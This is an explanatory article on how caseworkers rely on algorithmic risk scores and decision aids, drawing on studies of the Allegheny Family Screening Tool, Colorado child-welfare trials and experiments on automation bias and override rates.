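# Over-reliance on algorithmic decision aids by caseworkers, and when human review becomes a formality

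## What do decision aids do in casework, and what is the human reviewer for?

Caseworkers are front-line officials who make decisions about individual people, such as whether to investigate a report of child neglect, whether to grant a claimant a benefit, or which jobseekers should get extra help. Public agencies increasingly give them decision aids, software that supplies a score, flag, recommendation, summary or draft but leaves the formal decision to the worker. In a "human in the loop" arrangement, a person must decide or approve before the output takes effect, and agencies cite this as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. How well it works depends on what the person does, since someone can review every file and correct nothing (an empty review).

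Most of the evidence comes from child protection, where researchers have most closely studied the first decision, made at the hotline. American hotlines take over 4 million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Agencies cannot investigate them all, and an investigation burdens the family even when it finds nothing. So someone has to screen each report in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without one).

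The law takes part of that choice away. In Pennsylvania, the county must investigate every report that alleges abuse as state law defines it, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The county has discretion over the other reports, which mostly concern neglect. These made up about three quarters of reports in 2017 (11,751 of 15,768), according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

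Few people handle these reports. In April 2019, Allegheny had 23 call-screener posts, with four people working on a weekend evening and fifteen on a weekday afternoon, and a typical report took 30 to 60 minutes to process. Elsewhere, the decision itself can be faster. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of screening in a Colorado county, describes a team that usually reviews a report the day after the call and spends five to ten minutes on it.

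Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, treat call screening as a high-turnover job and warn that agencies lose knowledge when staff leave. In late 2017, departures, medical leave and a rise in calls stretched Allegheny's hotline so thin that screeners dropped the normal procedure and sorted reports into three piles by how serious they seemed. A week or two later, some of the reports in the "likely not serious" pile turned out to have high risk scores. The department had no monitoring for this and later wrote that it was lucky to have caught the problem.

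### Checklists, scores and text tools

The most common aid is a checklist. The worker answers set questions about the family, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a level of risk. About two thirds of US states use some version of one such product, Structured Decision Making, and most of the rest have their own checklist, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The department criticizes checklists because they have to be short enough to fill in quickly, many of their items are subjective, and workers make mistakes in completing them. It runs a competing kind of tool, so it is not a neutral judge. Because the worker supplies the answers, she also influences the result.

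To build a statistical risk score, developers take thousands of old cases, find which recorded facts tended to precede an outcome such as a child's removal from home, and create a formula that applies those patterns to each new case. The inputs come from government databases. Allegheny's tool works this way, and Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have adopted similar ones. By 2021, 26 states had at least considered predictive analytics in child welfare, according to an American Civil Liberties Union survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

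The newest aids are text tools, which summarise a file or draft a document and typically make no recommendation. In July 2026 Fairfax County, Virginia, described a program, Beam Notes, that turns what people say in a meeting into structured case notes. It also condensed more than 800 pages of medical records into a summary in under half an hour. The county had tried it with 40 staff and was extending it to 150 more. Practitioners must check every note for accuracy themselves. Washington County uses a platform called Augintel. StateScoop reported that it searches case notes, medications, family members and past services and presents them in condensed form. A tool like this affects which facts a worker has in front of her when she decides, even though it doesn't recommend a decision.

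### How a report moved through the Allegheny tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool went live in August 2016 in the county that includes Pittsburgh. Until then, the county's screeners had used no assessment tool. They could look people up in a data warehouse that links child-protection histories with jail, court and health records. But Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners had little guidance on how to weigh these records, that the county could not tell whether screeners had checked them, and that screeners never learned what happened to the families. The county wanted more consistent decisions. It also worried that screeners were closing reports on high-risk children and investigating low-risk ones, though "high-risk" here meant a high score from the new model itself.

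Under the first version of the tool, in use until November 2018, a report went through these steps.

1. A call came in, from a teacher, say, or a relative. The screener took down the allegation and identified the children and adults involved.
2. She looked up their records in the data warehouse and entered the details of the report in the case-management system.
3. She ran the tool, which the county required before anyone could finalise a decision. A score from 1 to 20 appeared on her screen. For roughly one report in ten the databases held too little information, and no score appeared.
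4. She weighed the score against everything else and recommended one of three courses: close the report, send someone out for a preliminary look (a "field screen"), or open a formal investigation.
5. A supervisor made the decision.

To produce the score in step 3, the tool made two predictions for each child from more than 100 factors. The first was the chance that, if the county investigated, the child would be living in a court-ordered placement outside the home within two years. The second was the chance that, if the county closed the report, somebody would report the child again within two years. The developers divided each set of probabilities into twenty equal bands. The score is therefore a ranking rather than a probability, and a score of 20 means that the child is in the top twentieth for predicted risk.

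The screener saw only the highest score across both predictions and all the children. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an example with two children. The older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for a new report, and the younger scores 7 and 11, so the screen shows 15. A household with many children therefore has more chances to produce a high score.

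Under a separate rule for high scores, the tool labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child had a placement score of 18 or more, and the screener could no longer close it on her own recommendation. The threshold applied only to the placement score (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*), so a report with a displayed score of 19 might or might not carry the label, depending on which prediction had produced that score. The county chose the cut-off to catch as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of a fatal or near-fatal injury.

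The label "mandatory" was misleading. On an older web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services told the public that allegations with this label "must be investigated". Its FAQ kept the word "mandatory" in quotation marks because a supervisor could override the label, as long as she documented it. An override, here and throughout, is a decision that departs from what the tool recommends. If the supervisor did send the report on, the investigator never saw the score, so the tool's direct influence ended at the hotline.

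The county still uses the tool, under different rules. The second version, introduced in November 2018, stopped predicting new reports and predicted only placement. It also added a default at the bottom of the scale to match the one at the top. In the most recent detailed account, from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services in April 2024, a report with a score of 18 to 20 and at least one child under 16 gets a "high-risk protocol" label, and the software preselects an investigation. A report with a score of 1 to 12 in which every child is at least seven gets a "low-risk protocol" label, and the software preselects closure. Screeners see the label instead of the score in both cases, so they cannot tell an 18 from a 20. Supervisors can override either default. The low-risk group was much narrower in 2018, when the label required a score under 11 and no child younger than 12. On its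 current web page, also titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county describes the tool as designed to "support, not replace, professional judgment".

### What the person is supposed to add

First of all, agencies expect the reviewer to have information the tool lacks. In Allegheny's original design, the developers deliberately left the current allegation out of the model because they thought the algorithm was best at assessing long-term risk and only the screener could judge what the caller had just described. Screeners later asked for the second version to include the allegation, and the department agreed because this raised their confidence in the score. A screener who now weighs the allegation alongside the score may be counting it twice. Screeners still have plenty of information that the databases lack, such as how the caller sounded or that the father with the arrest record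 moved out last month.

The reviewer is also there to catch mistakes, since government records contain many. Allegheny County acknowledges in its FAQ that when one person has two identity numbers in the system, the score can miss whatever is recorded under the second. Screeners cannot change a score, but they can open the underlying records and use a function the county added to report scores that look wrong.

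Human involvement also means that someone can answer for the decision. A family that wants to know why an investigator came to the door can ask a supervisor, who can give reasons and take the blame. Some laws require a human decision-maker partly for this reason. *Humans in the Loop*, a law-review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), separates the human's roles more finely than agencies tend to. It lists correction, which includes fixing errors, adjusting to the situation and countering bias, as well as resilience, justification, the dignity of the person affected, and accountability.

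A reviewer needs contact with the case to add missing facts, and some idea of how the tool goes wrong to catch its errors. Accountability requires only her name on the form, so it is the easiest of these jobs to satisfy on paper. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that when such arrangements fail, the causes are often outside the reviewer's control, and she becomes a scapegoat.

### Relying too much and relying too little

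Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong and the worker's own judgement, properly used, would have been right. A screener over-relies if she closes a report because the score is 4, although the caller has described injuries that would otherwise have made her send an investigator. If she would have closed the report even without a score, the outcome is just as bad, but it is not over-reliance because the tool did not cause it.

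Under-reliance is rejecting the tool when it is right and the worker is wrong. A supervisor under-relies if she overrides a high-risk label because the latest allegation sounds trivial, even though the long history behind the score does point to danger.

Both terms describe how a particular decision turned out, while two others describe tendencies in the person deciding. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the worker acts on bad advice. For example, a benefits officer stops a payment because the software flags fraud, even though a payslip in the file disproves it. In an error of omission, the worker fails to act because no flag appeared. For example, a screener does not open a family's records because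 the family's score is low.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. For example, a screener might see an absurd score for a family she knows and ignore every score after that.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on the two tendencies has focused on different kinds of task. Research on automation bias comes mostly from cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a right answer exists at the moment of decision and a careful person could in principle find it. Research on algorithm aversion comes mostly from forecasting, where some error is unavoidable whoever makes the prediction. Hotline screening involves both a question of fact, such as whether a child is hurt tonight, and a forecast, such as whether a court will remove her within two years.

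A supervisor who completely trusts a score of 18 can still have a good reason to override it and close the report. The score estimates one kind of risk, while the decision also depends on what the caller said, whether an investigator visited last month, and what resources the agency has.

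## How can over-reliance be told apart from justified agreement?

Agencies can most easily measure how often their workers accept the tool's recommendations. If a county's supervisors accept 94% of them, they may be approving recommendations without checking them, or they may be reading each file carefully and finding that the tool is usually right. A low acceptance rate is just as ambiguous, because an override can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Interpreting either rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and in casework people rarely know that.

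### What an override rate leaves out

Take a yes-or-no decision that has a right answer. Let e be the share of cases the tool gets wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of the tool's right answers that reviewers wrongly overturn. The share of final decisions that are correct is then

accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·d

Suppose a decision aid is wrong in a share e of cases, and reviewers fix a share d of its errors but spoil a share f of its right answers. Accuracy after review is then (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·d, the right answers left alone plus the errors fixed. Without review, accuracy would be 1 − e, so review helps only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f, meaning that reviewers fix more answers than they spoil.

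Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases with the same tool, which gets 100 of them wrong. Workers in each office override the tool 60 times.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Tool errors corrected (out of 100) | 55 | 6 |
| Right answers spoiled (out of 900) | 5 | 54 |
| Correct final decisions (out of 1,000) | 950 | 852 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 85.2% |

Both offices would report an agreement rate of 94%, but Office A's workers improve on the tool's own accuracy of 90%, while Office B's workers lower it. Office B's workers would have done equally well by overriding the tool on 60 files chosen at random, since 60 random files contain on average 6 of the tool's errors and 54 of its right answers.

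People who follow a tool equally often can differ widely in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a tool that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their decisions are 100% correct if they override all of the tool's errors and nothing else, but 33.3% correct if they override only correct outputs.

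The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. A tool that errs in one case out of ten gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so reviewers correct more errors than they introduce only if they are more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. Reviewers with some skill at spotting errors can therefore still make decisions less accurate overall.

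In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode 30.5% of its advice, of which 20.8 percentage points were right advice and 9.7 were wrong advice. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But because the system was right three times as often as it was wrong, overriding it would have improved their accuracy only if they had rejected wrong advice at more than three times the rate of right advice. Their ratio was well below that, so they would have done better to accept everything.

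Accuracy can also rise without anyone getting better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI system, and some also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical specifications. Seeing the two conclusions agree made people follow the overall advice more often, even though the experimenters had chosen the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. Seeing them disagree made no difference to what people did. When a tool is usually right, following it more often tends to raise accuracy, so an agency that looked only at accuracy could mistake extra deference for better judgement.

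The formula gives every error the same weight, which no child protection agency would do. Suppose Office B's workers made all their overrides to investigate reports the tool would have closed. Six children in danger would have received a visit, and 54 investigations would have been needless. An agency that considers a missed child more than nine times as bad as a needless investigation should prefer these overrides to no review. That would be a reason to investigate more reports, but it wouldn't show that the workers had chosen well which ones to investigate.

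### What the worker would have decided alone

A low d shows that errors are getting through, but not whether workers over-relied on the tool or would have made the same mistakes without it. Some researchers call both cases over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, uses the term whenever a user accepts incorrect advice.

To distinguish over-reliance from justified agreement, experimenters often ask people for a decision before showing them the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) then calculates the "agreement fraction", which is how often people agree with the AI system, and the "switch fraction", which is how often they adopt its answer after first disagreeing. The switch fraction is more informative because someone who already agreed may not have relied on the advice. But it counts both good and bad switches, so *Measuring and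 mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats it as a description of what people do, not a measure of whether they were right to do it.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases that matter into four outcomes, which the table gives in the terms used here.

| First decision | Tool's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her decision | Correct self-reliance |
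| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the tool |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her decision | Under-reliance |

Asking for a first decision may change the behaviour under study, since people who have committed to an answer may be inclined to defend it. The alternative is to have a control group decide the same cases without the tool. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method where no first decision is available. If 40% of unaided people disagree with the tool about a case, but only 10% of people who saw its advice do, then the advice has persuaded three quarters of those who would otherwise have disagreed. The researchers average this figure separately for correct and incorrect advice. The result is an estimate for the group and can't identify which workers deferred.

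Both methods need cases with known answers, but a hotline agency learns much less about families whose reports a screener closed than about those an investigator visited. Researchers have therefore looked for situations in which they know the tool was wrong, even if they don't know what the right decision was, and one arose by accident in Allegheny County.

### The Allegheny fault

In the first version of Allegheny's tool, some of the database queries that fed the score wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw scores based on wrong inputs. A father with several jail bookings, for example, could be scored as if he had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores that screeners had seen, up to December 2017, with the scores that the model should have produced. Some of the differences had causes other than the faulty queries, such as the county identifying a different adult as the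 alleged perpetrator after the call.

In a longer 2022 version of the study, De-Arteaga and colleagues examine 10,946 scored reports that screeners were free to close. Their counts imply that the score on the screen was correct for only 22% of these reports. It was too low for 53% and too high for 24%, though often only slightly. The fault also left the "mandatory screen-in" label off 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have carried it, while only 41 reports carried it by mistake.

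This mattered because screeners took the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 65% of the reports that would have received the label, and afterwards they investigated 77%. For all other reports, the share fell from 61% to 49%.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest, according to the original 2020 paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues. If screeners had followed the scores blindly, they would have been equally likely to investigate reports with the same displayed score, whatever the correct score. Among reports that should have had the label, the share that screeners investigated hardly varied with the displayed score, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

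These investigations appear to have been worthwhile. After the visits, the county accepted more than half of the under-scored families in that band for services, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators never saw the score, so it can't have influenced them directly.

Screeners could do this because they had heard the call and could still open the data warehouse, where the correct records remained. They fixed many individual decisions, but they don't seem to have noticed the fault causing the errors, and it stayed in place. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have noticed it if the tool had displayed its inputs, but they also consider that screeners might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

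There is much less evidence on scores that were too high. In the 2020 paper, screeners investigated 66% of all reports that carried the label and 57% of those that carried it wrongly, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise a bad label. The longer version instead compares wrongly labelled reports with similar reports without a label. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly labelled reports, so the label seems to have made screeners more likely to investigate. There are also signs that those investigations led to services less often. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this a hint of automation bias.

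Both findings could be true, since screeners may discount a wrong label somewhat and still follow it more than they should. But 41 reports are too few to be confident in either. If the 2020 paper had about as many, its figure of 57% has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points, and the difference from 66% could easily be chance. Closing a labelled report also required a supervisor's approval, so some screeners may have followed the label to avoid having to get it. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that screeners resist a falsely reassuring score, but it provides little evidence about whether they resist a false alarm.

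Even the stronger half of the result has a serious weakness, because the fault did not affect reports at random. Replacing a count with zero changes a score only if the family had something to count, so the reports with scores that were too low probably involved families with more in their records. The longer version compares reports with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, and finds that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. It is far more likely that these families gave other grounds for concern than that a low score made screeners more suspicious. This fits the claim that screeners used other information, but it doesn't show how many more of these reports they would have investigated had they seen the correct score.

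The "correct" score here is the one the model would have produced from the right data, and it can still be wrong about the child. A screener who opens the records can discover that the database contains three jail bookings and that the score looks strangely low. But if the model gives too much weight to accurate data, she has no discrepancy to find. The study therefore tests whether people catch faulty data, which is probably easier than catching a faulty model. Nobody recorded what the screeners would have decided without a score. Many of them had also learned the job before the tool existed, so De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether later recruits would have done as well.

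### Following advice when it fits a stereotype

An agreement rate can also hide that workers follow the tool for some people and not for others. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that screeners responded to the score differently depending on the child's race. The screeners' discretion narrowed the racial gap in investigations. If the county had investigated the reports with the highest displayed scores, it would have investigated 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others. Screeners investigated 62% and 53%, respectively.

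In three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether this kind of unevenness or automation bias better describes how people treat an algorithm's advice. They call the unevenness selective adherence, meaning that people adopt advice about a person when it matches a stereotype about that person's group.

In the first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the same teachers. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants who believed it came from an algorithm did not follow it more than the others did, which is evidence against people having a special weakness for algorithms.

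In the second experiment, with 904 participants, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, but participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

The third experiment is the most relevant to casework, because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants wary. That is plausible, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the result. Perhaps officials would have behaved differently from the earlier participants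 even without the scandal, or perhaps they knew what answer the researchers hoped for. Selective adherence is therefore still a real possibility, but the one experiment on officials did not confirm it.

The null result on automation bias also doesn't rule out over-reliance, because the comparison shows only whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert who gives the same advice. A participant who defers too readily to both, and to the same degree, would show no automation bias on this test but would still be over-relying on the algorithm.

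People can also follow a tool because it tells them what they already believe. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on trust. An officer who works like this may have a high agreement rate but hardly rely on the system at all. She will reject some of its bad advice, but it will seldom correct her, and nobody will catch a mistake they both make. For this reason, *‘Just like I thought’* describes limits to the hope that a fair system could correct human bias.

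### Wrong marks with an AI label

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed the uncertainty about the right answer. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work, already marked 5 out of 10, beside a list stating which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grader. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

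When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark, while those who believed it came from an AI system ended up 1.58 points away. The second gap is about 14% larger. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, which they report as their main result.

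When the mark was too lenient, the average distance was 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that could well be chance. The label may still have had an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 points lower under the AI label to 0.41 points higher. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks, which is better evidence for the asymmetry than a significant result for harsh marks and a non-significant one for lenient marks.

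The label matters less than these percentages suggest. A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. When the mark carried a colleague's name, teachers still left almost half of that error in place on average, although the list beside the work made the fair mark easy to find. The AI label added another tenth of the 3-point error. Most of the failure to correct was ordinary deference to an existing mark, and an agency could expect some deference to any first opinion, whether from a person or a program.

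It's less clear why the label made a difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to perceived ability, meaning that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they thought the AI grader was competent. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both situations, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. The teachers also gave their ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit their choice.

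Harsh and lenient errors have rough counterparts in casework. A benefits officer can wrongly leave a sanction or a payment in place, and if officers behaved like these teachers, an AI label would make the wrong sanction more likely to stand. But this extrapolates far from one exercise about a hypothetical student, with no time pressure and no consequences. Every teacher also received a wrong mark, so the experiment can measure only how well people correct errors, the d in the formula. It gives no estimate of f, the share of right answers that the same teachers would have wrongly changed, so a teacher who suspects every mark might have looked like an excellent reviewer.

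## How much does a risk score change what caseworkers decide?

In most field studies, giving caseworkers a risk score has changed few of their decisions about which families to investigate. The better studies compare reports that workers screened with a score to similar reports they screened without one. In one randomised trial, children came to less harm when workers had the score, even though they were no more likely to investigate the children with high scores.

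### What teams in Douglas County did with the score

The most direct evidence comes from Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), who transcribed screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Caseworkers there screen reports in teams. The county had just introduced a tool that scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed outside the home within two years, and it randomly chose which teams could see the score. It filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports, only some of which went to teams that could see the score.

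A team looked up the family's history, read the report and discussed it, which took about 12 minutes on average. The team was supposed to open the score and consider it only after forming an initial opinion.

When a score matched the team's view, the team noted this and moved on, and nobody in the transcripts questioned the score. Mid-range scores frustrated people because the team had to either investigate or close the report, and a score of 12 didn't clearly support either choice. The screen also showed how often children with each score ended up in a placement, which a team could have used to decide what level of risk justified a visit, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

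When the score contradicted their judgment, caseworkers usually looked for reasons it was wrong. One team closed a report despite a score of 19, reasoning that the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Some of their reasons were good. The model did not use the current allegation, so its score could not reflect a new injury or a divorce that had set off a parent's drinking. Other reasons came from misunderstanding the model. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model didn't use those records. All the caseworkers had taken a three-hour training course, though some admitted they had not read the materials.

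Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had meant to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had meant to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker felt uneasy, and the team proposed a joint investigation to the colleagues handling the open report.

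The researchers also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate reports with higher scores, and found no significant association (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04). They treat this as confirmation that the score rarely changed minds, but the evidence is weak. Within the margin of error, a ten-point rise in the score could go with odds of investigation 1.8 times as high or less than half as high. A flat relationship also doesn't show that teams ignored the score. High-scoring families often already have an open case, which is a reason to close a new report, so the relationship might have been flat or even negative without the tool.

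The transcripts are better evidence than the regression, although they come from one county when its tool was new. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were watching and may have wanted to look independent.

The recordings were part of a larger randomised trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman reported in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). According to Eiermann and colleagues' summary, teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but no less likely to close low-risk ones. The three researchers, who also worked on the transcript study, suggest that caseworkers worry more about missing a child in danger than about making a needless visit. That worry gives them a reason to act on a score of 19 but little reason to be reassured by a 3.

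### Less harm with the same number of investigations

The trial with the most striking result took place in another Colorado county, one of the largest in the state. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised access to a similar score among 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. They assigned whole households, and a family kept its assignment if it was reported again. In Douglas County, assignment went by team and day, so a family first screened without the score could easily be screened with it the next time, which makes children's later outcomes harder to study.

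Teams of about six had to agree on each decision. One member read out the allegation, another (usually the supervisor) looked up the score, and then the team deliberated. Nobody had to consult the tool, but the teams' notes contain a score for at least 73% of the children for whom one was available.

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state. They built an index from six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits. Access to the tool lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions involving injuries fell by 21%, from 0.17 per child to about 0.13, though this result narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068).

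These numbers have changed between drafts. The January 2025 abstract reported a 29% fall in injuries. An early version also reported a highly significant reduction in the gaps in harm between groups of children, but that result came from a fault in how a statistical command handled the variables. In the newest version, the gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrink by 50 to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero.

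Teams with the score investigated about the same share of children as teams without it, both overall and at each score level. Grimon and Mills argue that the tool instead helped teams choose better among children with similar scores. Among children whose reports the teams closed, those screened with the tool later came to less harm, by 0.06 standard deviations. Investigators, who normally did not know the score, also found injuries on a larger share of the children they visited, an increase of about 5 percentage points from 6%.

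The teams' notes suggest how this might have happened. With the tool available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The first difference is borderline significant (p = 0.059) and the second is significant (p = 0.039). Perhaps teams had more time to think about what was new in the report because a single number summarized the family's history. But Grimon and Mills acknowledge that any number on the screen might have reminded people to consider the history.

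The benefit is large for such a small change in the discussion. Suppose the tool led teams to swap a third of their investigations, so that 10% of all children gained a visit and another 10% lost one. To lower average harm by 0.05 standard deviations, each swap would have to prevent 0.5 standard deviations, slightly more than the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not (0.46). That seems like a lot for one investigation, unless most of the gain came from a few children in great danger. Some evidence suggests that it did, since the share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, or about 20 children. However, the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and an estimate that depends on 20 children could be quite different in another county.

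The results on race are even less certain. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, but the rates were comparable when teams had the tool. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared may contain as few as 23 children, perhaps from a dozen families. Across all scores, the tool lowered the investigation rate for Black children by 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Evidence from Allegheny, a much larger county, offers some support. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that its tool reduced the gap between Black and White children in screening and in removals from home.

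### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The Colorado trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score and forbids others. So Grimon and Mills simulated one, using the children whom teams had screened without the tool. They ranked these children by score and assumed the algorithm would select the top 30% for investigation, the same share as the teams selected.

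When the team and the algorithm agreed, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. When the team investigated a report that the algorithm would have closed, the researchers assumed the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. When the team closed a report that the algorithm would have selected for investigation, the researchers subtracted an assumed benefit of investigating from the harm the child later suffered, and repeated the calculation for benefits of different sizes.

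These assumptions favour the algorithm, since some children would surely have been worse off without a visit. Children still did slightly better under teams with the tool than they would have under the algorithm alone, unless a visit prevents an implausibly large amount of harm (more than one standard deviation). The difference is well within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and algorithm did better together than either would have alone. Their data on harm support a weaker claim, that handing the decision to the algorithm would probably not have helped. Their evidence on who gets investigated is stronger, because the algorithm alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did.

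They also asked whether teams should have followed high scores a little more often. Among children who scored 20 and whose reports the teams closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool but only 0.1 with it. Teams with the tool seem to have known which top-scoring children they could safely leave unvisited, so a rule requiring a visit for every score of 20 would have caught little extra harm. This difference is also not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

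### A score that only morning teams could see

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical accident rather than a randomised trial. A large county in the western United States introduced a risk score in December 2021, but teams could see it only in morning sessions, not afternoon ones, because of a limit in the county's case-management system. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial and has a professional stake in tools of this kind.

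Their dataset has about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each representing one child on one report. They conclude that access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports and made no difference for high-risk ones. In the most fully adjusted estimates, the investigation rate was about 9 percentage points lower for the "low" and "medium" categories and hardly changed for "very low". Low-risk families that got a response were also more likely to get an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation, though this result varies with the adjustments.

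These results are suggestive at best, despite the size of the dataset. The main regressions use 6,845 observations, about 5% of the total. Haim and Vaithianathan set out the natural design, which is to test whether the difference between morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool arrived. But they explain that unreliable timestamps prevented them from telling morning from afternoon sessions before then. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what one would expect if the score mainly discouraged investigations. Morning teams may always have investigated more, but nobody can check this without knowing which of the earlier sessions were in the morning. Haim and Vaithianathan also describe the effect on low-risk reports inconsistently, as an increase in one passage and a decrease in others.

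Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the effects faded after the first months, even though facilitators seemed to consult the score more often over time. They offer three explanations: workers may have started to disregard the score, they may have learned what they could from it, or the model may have become less accurate. If workers had learned from the score, they would have applied those lessons in the afternoon too, and the difference between sessions would have disappeared even though the tool still influenced their decisions.

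That explanation works less well for Allegheny County. An evaluation by Allegheny County DHS (2019) compared decisions made with its tool to those made before the tool existed, so any lessons workers had absorbed should still have shown up as an effect. It found that a larger share of the children whom screeners sent for investigation turned out to need further action or were reported again within 60 days, but this improvement also partly faded. Workers may pay attention to a new score for a while and then go back to their old habits, but neither study followed individual workers.

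### Why the results differ

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. The score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

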